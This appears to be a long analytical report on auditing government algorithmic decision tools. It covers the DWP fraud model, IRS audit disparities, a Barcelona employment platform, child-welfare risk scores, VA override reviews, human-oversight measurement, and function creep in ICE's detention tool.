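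The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain under the Brexit agreements, looked into the model after reports of discrimination. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says classified information from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage and took no further action. The assurance about the model's inputs may well be right, but other information can correlate with nationality. DWP's ratio of 2.27 covers all foreign nationals, so it doesn't prove the IMA wrong about EU citizens. A separate ratio for EU citizens would be better evidence than a list of inputs.

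The department also claims that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random control group. DWP says this group combines random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the group is high-risk and DWP counted the frauds without reweighting, the model could hardly score above 2. For example, if 20% of high-risk requests and none of the others were fraudulent, the mixed group's rate would be 10%, half the high-risk rate. DWP must have reweighted the results or meant something else by "equal proportions", but the assessment does not explain which.

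Even an accurate figure for how many times better than chance a model performs is little guide to how much fraud it misses. The model in the worked case is four times as good as chance but misses 60% of the errors. DWP's checks of low-risk requests should allow it to estimate its own missed fraud, but the assessment does not include an estimate. Peter Schofield, then the department's top official, told MPs that it had no formal random programme to measure how many requests are fraudulent. He said DWP infers the amount of fraud from wider fraud statistics, which put it between zero and £60 million in 2024–25 (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

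DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination. It kept the model running but promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis. Retraining could help older claimants if it corrects their low hit rate. It may do little about differences by nationality, because the hit rates for UK and non-UK nationals are already nearly equal.

Outsiders can check little of this. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025 with the same title as the assessment, DWP withholds 17 items, including the model's name and how often DWP uses it. DWP officials have argued that publishing too much would help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs*. That is a good reason to keep the inputs and cut-off secret, but a weaker one for withholding hit rates by age group.

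### The test of a model for choosing reviews

In 2026 DWP began testing another model on existing Universal Credit claims. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps choose claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff check whether claims are correct. DWP says these reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. Sarah Healey, Schofield's successor, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. Some of the selection criteria will stay confidential.

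The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Reviewers therefore examine nearly four correct claims for every wrong one. A better way of choosing claims could spare many people an intrusive review. If the model raised the share of reviews that find an error to 30%, reviewers would examine just over two correct claims for every wrong one. DWP's assurance that staff will make every decision doesn't help people whose correct claims are selected by the model, because the review itself is the burden for them.

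The group also objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants. The 2025 figures for the advances model support this objection for older and non-UK claimants. They don't support it for disabled claimants, because the model flagged people who reported an illness only about a third as often as others. However, reported illness isn't the same as legal disability, and too few flagged claimants had answered DWP's equality questions for the department to measure disability itself. The disparity by disability in the February 2024 analysis could have been in either direction.

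IBTimes UK did not report how DWP designed the trial. A convincing trial would have reviewers check a mix of claims chosen by the model, claims chosen the existing way and claims chosen at random, without telling them which were which. DWP could then compare hit rates, estimate the errors the model misses and calculate false-positive rates by group. Doing this before a full launch matters because the department's own analyses found disparities in several other pilot models, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

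### Race in American tax audits

Agencies often don't record the characteristic that a reviewer needs to compare outcomes between groups. The US tax agency, the IRS, does not ask taxpayers their race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range is wide because inferring race is uncertain.

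The IRS also audits some returns at random for research. These audits gave the researchers evidence about errors on returns that the agency's usual methods would not have selected. The racial gap in audit rates came mainly from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Among them, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, although its selection methods did not use race.

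The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Trying to avoid audits that find nothing tended to raise those rates, as did targeting wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. The first approach maximises the hit rate, which counts a $200 mistake and a $20,000 one equally. An agency can therefore create a racial gap in audits just by choosing what its model is designed to detect.

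In 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, acknowledged the problem and told Congress that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits focused on this credit and similar ones. Fewer audits would not necessarily change the ratio between groups. For the five IRS systems that lacked up-to-date impact assessments in 2026, outsiders have little to compare with the earlier findings.

### An employment agency from end to end

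A low selection rate is the bad result in employment services, because being selected brings an opportunity rather than the burden that follows a fraud model's flag. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. Its analysts use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

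The audit mapped seven stages, but the agency's records allowed measurement at only some of them.

| Stage | What happens | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer describes the job | No procedure for checking whether the requirements exclude people unfairly |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes the vacancy | No way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Search terms | The analyst chooses filters and keywords | No record of the choices |
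| 4. Search | TalentClue filters and ranks candidates | Sex and age are available as filters; the supplier keeps the ranking method secret |
| 5. Results | The platform returns matching profiles | No record of who was left out; women matched to lower-paid vacancies |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates | Women shortlisted less often for full-time and better-paid jobs |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | No systematic record of outcomes |

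A reviewer who compared only registered candidates with those hired would have found little wrong. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even this comparison is limited, because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers.

Salary gaps had already appeared at the matching stage, where the vacancies matched to women offered an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women's tendency to work in lower-paid sectors doesn't fully explain the difference, since a gap remained in 15 of the 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12.

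Shortlisting widened some gaps between women and men. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.758. Both ratios are below 0.8, a threshold from American employment guidelines that has no legal force in Spain. In the lowest pay band and in part-time work, women did about as well as men or slightly better. In property and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, while in healthcare their share rose after shortlisting.

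Other gaps shrank. Age groups differed less in hiring than in shortlisting. Over the five years, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3. Both rates roughly halved, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, so the gap also narrowed relative to the rates themselves. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the agency had become fairer or its pool of candidates had changed.

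People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but don't appear in the data. They may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

Some of the findings need caution. Analysts shortlisted only 3.51% of non-binary candidates, but that is ten out of 285. The figures for country of origin don't fit together. The audit gives 242 as the size of the non-EU group and says 0.077% of that group reached employers, yet one person out of 242 would already be 0.4%. The main results rest on far more entries. But one person can appear many times, and the audit's significance tests assume independent entries, so the results may be less certain than they appear. (DWP avoided this by keeping one random request per claimant.)

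The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on qualifications, skills and experience. Galdón-Clavell therefore treats the disparities as signs of risk and does not attribute them to the software, the analysts or the employers. To tell these possible causes apart, the agency would need to record the search terms and filters, as well as the profiles that the platform left out.

### Whether the system improves anything

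A system can predict accurately and treat groups evenly without making anyone better off. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that agencies should evaluate a prediction tool as a policy change, by tracing how it affects staff decisions and then people's lives.

Evidence on whether predictive tools improve outcomes is mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising scheme that used students' data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. In another trial, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes, but most ignored it.

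To measure an effect, the agency must know what would have happened otherwise, and the right comparison depends on the question.

| Question | Comparison group |
|---|---|
| Does the model choose better cases than chance? | Randomly chosen cases, reviewed in the same way |
| Does it improve on the agency's previous method? | Similar cases that go through the old process at the same time |
| Does acting on a flag help? | Flagged cases, chosen at random, on which staff take no special action |
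| Does the whole scheme achieve its purpose? | Similar offices that do not yet use it |

DWP's figure of 2.9 addresses only the first question, and a fraud model can easily do better than chance. Before DWP introduced the advances model, claimants had to attend an appointment and prove their circumstances to get an advance. Those appointments may have stopped more fraud than the model does, though with a greater burden on honest claimants. Liu and colleagues call this kind of alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual". It may also be a few written rules or an official's judgement. It is often the most useful comparison, because few agencies would choose cases at random if they gave up their model.

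The savings do not settle the matter either. Schofield told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. He compared that period with the losses before 2020, when fraudsters obtained about 100,000 advances in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. Fraud has fallen since, but this is weak evidence of the model's effect because DWP introduced several controls over the same years and changed how it measures the losses. The model might also deter fraudsters from applying, which the £5 million would not include. A critic in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* noted that DWP justifies the tool as proportionate partly on the grounds that it is effective, so weak evidence of an effect weakens that justification.

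DWP uses a model to identify child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can act early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports the department's estimate that this prevents another 715 cases a month from falling into arrears, but does not state what DWP compared these cases with. Some parents in the flagged cases would have paid anyway, so counting every flagged case that stayed out of arrears as a success would exaggerate the benefit.

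A small trial could check the estimate. Suppose the model flags 2,000 cases in a month, and caseworkers contact 1,800 of them and leave a random 200 to the ordinary process. If 20% of the contacted group fall into arrears, compared with 30% of the others, contact has kept about 180 families out of arrears. Leaving families without early help is a serious drawback, but if caseworkers have time for only 1,800 calls, some families will miss out anyway, and a lottery among similar cases is a fair way to choose them.

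This design would not measure deterrence, because fraudsters respond to what they expect the agency to do, whether or not it checks their particular claim. To measure deterrence, the agency would have to introduce the model at some offices before others, in a random order, and use random checks at both sets of offices to compare fraud across whole areas.

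## What staff do with the system's output

DWP relies on staff to decide every request that its advances model flags, and many agencies offer the same reassurance about their own tools. When a person signs off on the decision, a reviewer can't tell from the model's error rate how often the agency gets cases wrong. Staff may catch the model's mistakes, let them through or add new ones, so the review has to measure the system and the staff together.

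### Four outcomes and two rates

Staff either follow the output or override it, meaning that they depart from it. Each case therefore falls into one of four cells.

| | Staff follow the output | Staff override it |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | Right decision | Spoiled decision |
| Output wrong | Error goes through | Corrected decision |

Two rates summarise the table:

correction rate = wrong outputs that staff correct / all wrong outputs

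spoiling rate = right outputs that staff override / all right outputs

Overriding a wrong output always corrects it if the decision is yes or no. But an officer who overrides a wrong pension amount can replace it with another wrong figure, which the reviewer should count as an uncorrected error.

In this invented example, two offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the same system, which is wrong in 100 of them.

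| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 882 | 828 |
| Right outputs overridden | 18 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 40 | 94 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 60 | 6 |
| Override rate | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Correction rate | 60% | 6% |
| Spoiling rate | 2% | 8% |
| Wrong final decisions | 58 | 166 |

The North office cut the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 58, while the South office raised it from 100 to 166 and would have done better to accept every output. A manager who tracked only overrides would think the two offices were alike.

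If e is the system's error rate, c the correction rate and s the spoiling rate, then

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Staff improve on the system only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × s, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that staff correct, and s is the share of its right answers that they spoil. When the system is wrong in 10% of cases, the correction rate has to be more than nine times the spoiling rate. If an upgrade cut the system's errors to 2% and the North office's correction and spoiling rates stayed the same, its staff would correct 12 errors per 1,000 cases but spoil about 20 right answers, making the decisions worse overall. An agency should therefore measure both rates again after any large change in accuracy.

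A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Staff who override 1% of outputs may have corrected every error if the system was wrong only in those cases, but at most a tenth of its errors if it was wrong in 10% of cases. Staff can also work around a tool without overriding it. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier fieldwork in which child-welfare workers coped with bad outputs by "gaming inputs". If an officer edits the form until the score looks right, the records will show only that the officer agreed with the system, unless the agency logs each run.

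To estimate both rates, a reviewer has to re-decide some cases in which staff followed the output and some in which they overrode it. Suppose staff made 10,000 decisions and overrode the system in 500. The reviewer re-decides 150 of the overrides and finds 90 justified, which suggests 300 corrections and 200 spoiled decisions among the 500. The reviewer also re-decides 300 of the 9,500 followed outputs and finds six wrong, which suggests 190 errors that staff let through. The correction rate is 300/490, or 61%, and the spoiling rate is 200/9,510, or 2.1%. But the 61% depends heavily on those six cases, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%.

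### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice, often after they have seen the system make a mistake.

Automation bias varies with the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers with no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from West Point, the US military academy, had about 60% lower odds than members of the public of following wrong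 AI advice on easy identification tasks, although the margin of error was wide.

The effort needed to correct a system's output also affects how often staff do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An agency that requires a written reason for every override, but none for agreement, makes it easier to agree than to override. It could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff followed the output.

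*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake among 125 caseworkers at non-profit groups in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the US benefit that helps poor households buy food. A control group worked unaided and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, and the share that were right ranged from 53% to 100%.

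Good suggestions helped a great deal. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time averaged 76% accuracy. But a wrong suggestion on an easy question cut their accuracy by two-thirds, so many must have given up an answer they would have got right alone. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau".

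An agency that tested only the chatbot would therefore have expected far better answers than clients would get. The exact rates may not carry over to a benefits office, because these caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. More than a third failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted on the job too, which seems reasonable.

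Staff may also have to correct a language model in the cases where it is weakest. Moon and colleagues tested language models on case notes from a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could help track a family's progress towards set goals, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, and practitioners would want support with those. A reviewer should calculate the correction rate separately for routine and difficult cases, because a good average may come entirely from the routine ones.

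### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a learned model to help them choose which calls to investigate. The model used administrative records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would go into foster care reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

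The county later found that faulty database queries had replaced some of the model's input values with zeros, so staff had seen some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown on screen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals through the end of 2017.

Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were mostly right, as social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the calls scored too low, but for only 15% of the others.

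Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the system had mistakenly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all the calls it marked. Below the top band of scores, overestimates had little visible effect on their decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff did as well as they did. The correct records were still available in the county's data system, and these employees had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. Services Australia trained its pension staff to trust the software's calculations, and they lacked the habit and practice of making their own assessments. Newer hotline staff who had always worked with a score might also have caught fewer errors.

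The study is a limited measure of how well staff correct errors. A recalculated score can still be wrong about a child, and staff may rightly override an accurate one because of something the caller said. Some records had also changed between the call and the recalculation, for instance when officials named a different person as the abuser. The researchers thought this had little effect on the scores, but it could have made staff look more perceptive than they were. The fault was also fairly easy to catch, because the file contained the information the model had missed. Staff would have no such discrepancy to find if a model gave too much weight to an accurate fact.

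### A trial with real families

Nobody knows on the day of a call which children will come to harm, so a reviewer of child-protection decisions often cannot fill in the four cells. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, compared outcomes instead. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned by household 4,681 children in a large Colorado county to two groups. The teams deciding which families to investigate could see a risk score, similar to Allegheny's, for only one group.

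Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. Staff wrote down the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, but they did not follow it mechanically. Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase. The teams' notes suggest that with the score, staff did not have to search through a family's history and could focus more on the new allegation, which the model did not use.

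This is better evidence than the Allegheny study on whether staff and a score work well together, because the score was assigned at random and the outcome came from hospital records. It isn't conclusive, because the main index of harm improved by only 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The county was also richer than average, its staff decided in groups, and their training included examples in which following the score would be wrong. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with scores did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. They also didn't test how often staff caught a faulty score.

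### Overrides in VA's disability software

Staff at the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) who decide disability claims use rule-based software that issues warnings and suggests ratings and start dates. They can override a warning or suggestion that doesn't fit the evidence or current policy. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (May 2026) examined overrides from April through September 2024.

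The inspectors sampled 298 overrides and excluded 54 that they could not confirm in the final decision. The remaining 244 represented an estimated 50,800 overrides of five types.

| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Sampled | Unwarranted or badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against an unnecessary repeat medical examination | 660 | 137 | 75% |
| Warning against rating the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 36% |
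| Prompt to consider extra money for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | None found |
| Calculator for the disability percentage | 12,600 | 24 | None found |
| Calculator for the start date | 160 | 12 | None found |

For the two kinds of warning in the first two rows, the inspectors estimated that 9,900 of 26,600 overrides (37%) had a problem, with a plausible range of 27% to 47%. In about 5,200 of these, staff should not have overridden the warning. In one of those cases, a veteran received separate ratings for flat feet and plantar fasciitis based on the same foot pain, and VBA overpaid about $3,700. In the other 4,700, staff were right to override the warning but gave an inadequate reason, so these don't count as wrong decisions.

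The inspectors' clean results are limited evidence that the overrides were warranted. The ten housebound cases they sampled represent 11,400 overrides, and even with no errors among the ten, up to 26% of the 11,400 could be unwarranted at 95% confidence. VBA's fiscal year 2025 analysis, which focused on the percentage calculator, found only about 64% of overrides accurate, whereas the inspectors accepted all 24 they sampled. If the true figure were 64%, the chance of 24 accurate overrides in a row would be about 1 in 45,000. The two reviews must have examined different kinds of cases or applied different standards.

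The inspectors put the cost of 12 overrides in the sample at about $67,200, of which $60,800 was overpaid benefits and the rest was needless medical examinations. This is not an estimate for all 50,800 overrides, and it can't simply be scaled up by the size of the sample, because the inspectors examined about a fifth of the repeat-examination overrides but only one in 425 of the double-rating overrides.

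VBA's software required a justification for every override, but VBA had never published guidance on what a justification should contain. When the inspectors asked, officials replied that it should explain why the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". That standard is hard to apply to a reason picked from a drop-down list. All 31 employees who discussed the matter with the inspectors said guidance would help.

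In January 2018, VBA assigned its local quality teams to review overrides. It removed the procedures in February 2019 after finding that the data was hard to sort and most overrides were correct. The software still had a page for these reviews, but several quality staff could not open it, users could not filter the list properly, and one office had over 15,000 overrides awaiting review. A separate dashboard for managers covered only 90 days at a time and did not show whether anyone had reviewed an override. It also counted overrides that staff had reversed before finishing the case.

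Because the inspectors sampled only overrides, they could find cases where staff replaced a correct output with a wrong one, but not cases where staff accepted a wrong output. For example, an earlier inspection, published in April 2025, had found that the start-date calculator produced inaccurate dates, yet staff overrode it only about 160 times in six months. They may have accepted many wrong dates, or they may have worked out the dates without using the calculator. Checking a sample of decisions that kept the suggested date would help show which happened.

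VBA agreed to all five recommendations. It promised guidance on justifications by July 31, 2026, and regular quality reviews and a new dashboard by the end of the year. The inspector general's web summary listed all five recommendations as open. The quality reviews also concern overrides, so VBA would need another check to find wrong outputs that staff follow.

### Checks an agency can run

*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that audits of fraud-detection tools should examine how people use a risk score as well as whether the model is accurate. Ugale directs the Program Integrity Alliance, a non-profit that works on public spending. Most agencies could begin such audits with data they already hold.

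Reviewers can start most easily with the time staff spend on each case. If a typical file has 40 pages and half of all decisions come within 50 seconds of opening it, most of the officers making those quick decisions cannot have read the evidence. A longer time doesn't prove that an officer read the file, because it may have been left open during a break. Reviewers also can't tell from the time whether a decision was right, so they should use it to choose cases for re-decision, not to score staff.

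An agency can directly measure how often staff correct the system's errors by planting test cases. It takes old cases with settled answers, changes the identifying details, gives some of them a wrong output and mixes them into the normal queue. If staff correct 24 of 40 wrong outputs, the correction rate is 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. The planted cases with right outputs give the spoiling rate, which is the share that staff wrongly change. The planted errors should resemble ones the system really makes, because absurd errors are too easy to spot. They should also be rare, or staff will become more alert than usual. It seems fair to tell staff that test cases exist, and the agency must make sure that no test case triggers a real payment or letter.

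An agency can also have officers record a provisional decision before they see the system's output. It can then tell officers who reached the same answer independently from those who deferred to the system. Suppose officers do this in 200 cases and at first disagree with the system in 30. After seeing the output, they change their minds in 24. If a blind re-decision shows that their first decision was right in 15 of those 24, the output misled them 15 times and helped them nine times. The extra step takes time, so an agency might use it in a random 5% of cases, or in every case where a mistake would be very serious.

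Comparing offices can reveal problems that don't show up in a national average. If re-decision shows that 4% of outputs are wrong, an office that has handled 3,000 cases with no overrides has probably let through about 120 errors. Smaller differences in override rates are harder to interpret, because one office may get more complicated claims. Reviewers can avoid this problem by sending the same planted cases to every office.

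### Whether human review is a safeguard

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the discretion of staff, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that such policies rest on the untested assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms, and that most research suggests they cannot.

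Some of that research studied professionals at work. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, typically for the worse, by detaining people the tool had recommended for release. Green also points out that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

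Green argues that human oversight fails, and that the promise of it also makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. Frontline staff then take the blame for the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the suppliers chose to put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

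Green also objects to guidance that treats frequent overrides as proof of real oversight. The four cells support this objection. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and staff override 5%, as their managers expect, at least four of every five overrides will reverse a correct decision. Agencies should repair or withdraw an algorithm that needs constant correction.

The Allegheny study and the later Colorado trial show that Green's claim that people cannot oversee these systems is too sweeping. Green mentions the Allegheny study only briefly, as an exception, and the Colorado trial is stronger evidence against the claim. But staff in both counties had information the model lacked and were used to forming their own view, and an agency can't assume the same of its own staff. Telling the public that a person reviews every case is therefore no evidence of safety until the agency has measured which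 errors its reviewers correct and which they introduce.

Green says that even reliable oversight would let leaders and suppliers escape responsibility, so the point about blame doesn't depend on those rates. That seems a reason to hold a senior official accountable for choosing the system, more than a reason to doubt the value of staff review. The Canadian directive holds a senior official accountable for monitoring the system.

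Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval of that justification. Planted cases in a pilot could supply some of the evidence, but the most convincing evidence comes from real use. In Colorado, the county had to let staff use the score with real families before anyone could know that it helped, and a strict version of Green's rule might have prevented that trial. A sensible exception would let the public approve a limited randomised trial first, and require the agency to publish the results before it seeks any further approval.

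## Use beyond the original purpose

Function creep, the gradual spread of a system beyond its approved use, often happens without anyone deciding on it. A manager may try an existing score on a new problem, or a supplier may change the software. Each change can seem too small to need a new review, so reviewers have to look for signs of function creep in the records.

### Six routes and their traces

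The examples in this table are invented.

| Route | Example | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
| New population | A pension calculator for people moving from another benefit starts to take first-time applicants | Claim codes that did not exist at approval; a jump in volume |
| New decision on an old score | A fraud team ranks its cases by a score meant for offering help | Exports to a team outside the approval; mentions of the score in that team's case notes |
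| Changed threshold | A supervisor lowers the cut-off from 80 to 70 | The history of settings; more flags from the same spread of scores |
| Changed policy aim | Ministers want a tool for finding underpayments to find overpayments instead | A policy memo, then a change to the rules; an output that becomes rare or vanishes |
| Reused data | A model for policing draws on housing applications | Data-sharing agreements; query logs; new fields in the model's list of inputs |
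| Supplier's update | A supplier replaces the language model behind a chat tool | Version numbers; different answers to a fixed set of test cases |

A new use is probably hardest to find when an agency applies an existing score to a different decision, as the US prison service did when it used a risk score to help choose prisoners for home confinement. The system still produces the same scores for the same people, and another team only has to copy them into a spreadsheet to use them. A reviewer should therefore search other teams' case notes for the score and ask their staff what they consult before making decisions.

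A changed threshold is easier to spot. Suppose 4% of claims score above 80 and 9% score above 70. If the flagged share rises from 4% to 9% in a week while the spread of scores stays the same, someone has probably lowered the threshold from 80 to 70.

Suppliers may change a model without telling the agency. To detect this, the agency can rerun the same 200 old cases every month and compare the outputs with the stored ones. If the model is a language model, the agency should first run each case several times to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

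Outsiders can compare an agency's published inventories from year to year. FedScoop found that DHS had moved some AI uses out of the high-impact class and only one into it. Bowman, the critic of the department's waiver powers, called a written justification "the minimum standard every downgrade should meet" and said DHS had applied it inconsistently. A new label doesn't prove that the use has changed, but it gives an auditor a reason to ask whether it has.

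### What counts as a new use

In 2021 GAO published an accountability framework for AI, which sets out good practice for agencies and questions for their auditors. Agencies don't have to follow it. The framework draws on a forum of 23 experts and a review of 68 publications.

One of its practices is that an agency should regularly ask whether a system is still useful and needed, and consider what measurements would lead it to retire the system. For example, a model trained on traffic in 2019 might have been useless in 2020, when the pandemic cut the number of cars on the road. A GAO official told AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence technology, that somebody must also be responsible for stopping a model that is no longer appropriate.

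Another practice is to identify the conditions, if any, under which an agency may expand a system "beyond its current use". GAO warns that a system that works in one region may fail in another because the population differs. In earlier work on medical AI, GAO found that developers often design a tool around one health system's patients, who may not resemble patients elsewhere. Auditors should ask what evaluations the agency has done and whether those evaluations identified any unacceptable uses.

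Like error limits, these conditions are most useful if the agency writes them before anyone wants to expand the system. The framework sets no level of acceptable performance, so an agency could follow it and still set very weak conditions.

M-25-21's binding definition of a significant modification covers an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that "meaningfully alters the AI's impact" and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This includes a significant change in "context, scope, or intended purpose", so a new use can qualify even if the code stays the same. A reviewer can ask whether the last evaluation would now mislead a reader about what the system does. If so, the agency must follow the reassessment procedures in its impact assessment. It must also reconsider any waiver when the conditions of use change significantly.

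The definition may miss a series of small changes that together transform a system, even if none is significant alone. An agency should therefore compare each new version with the version it approved as well as the previous one.

A tool that is not classified as high-impact does not require an impact assessment, so it has no reassessment procedures. The agency must assess any high-impact use before it begins, but if staff start using the tool for high-impact decisions, the assessment will happen only if someone notices. The chief AI officer can reclassify a use at any time.

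Vought also requires agencies to reuse data, models and code, and says they should "where possible" streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. A streamlined approval makes sense when two offices process the same form. But the team describing how closely the uses are related will usually be the one that wants the quicker approval, so it may overstate the similarity.

### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

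ICE began using the Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 to help decide whether to detain people while the government tried to deport them. The rule-based tool assigns points to facts from databases and an interview, rates a person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high, and turns the two ratings into a recommendation.

The tool originally had four possible recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, release, or let a supervisor decide. An ICE supervisor made the final decision in every case. The tool was meant to reduce detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to flee, according to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021). Others could be released under supervision, according to *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018).

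ICE could change the points for each fact, the severity of each offence, the cut-offs between risk levels and the recommendation for each pair of ratings. Even the first version reflected policy as well as risk. It classed drink-driving as a low-severity offence, which normally scored two points, but gave it seven points, the same as homicide.

Koulish and Evans counted 19 changes to the algorithm between 2012 and 2016. ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017, which left only detention or referral to a supervisor. DHS said it removed "release" to match an executive order, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. President Trump had signed the order early in his first term to end what the order called "catch and release". Officers could still release someone, but only by overriding the tool.

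In the largest national dataset that Koulish and Evans obtained, covering about 455,000 decisions, ICE released 8% of people, offered bond to 11% and held the rest without bond. By 2019 it was holding nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk rating.

The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a news report that the number of people with no criminal history whom ICE booked into detention tripled in 2017, to more than 43,000. That figure is weaker evidence about the tool because it depends on how many people ICE arrested as well as how many it released, and because the release option existed for almost half the year. The fall in releases can't show how much difference the tool made either, because the executive order also changed what officers were supposed to do.

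The way ICE judged the tool made the earlier changes more likely. Koulish and Evans report that officials used how often officers disagreed with the tool as a core measure of its performance, and adjusted the algorithm towards the officers' preferences. Suppose the tool recommends release in 1,000 cases and officers detain 400 of those people anyway. If designers rewrite the rules to recommend detention for those 400, the disagreement disappears, but nobody has learned whether any of them would have missed a hearing. ICE had not validated the ratings against whether people actually fled or proved dangerous.

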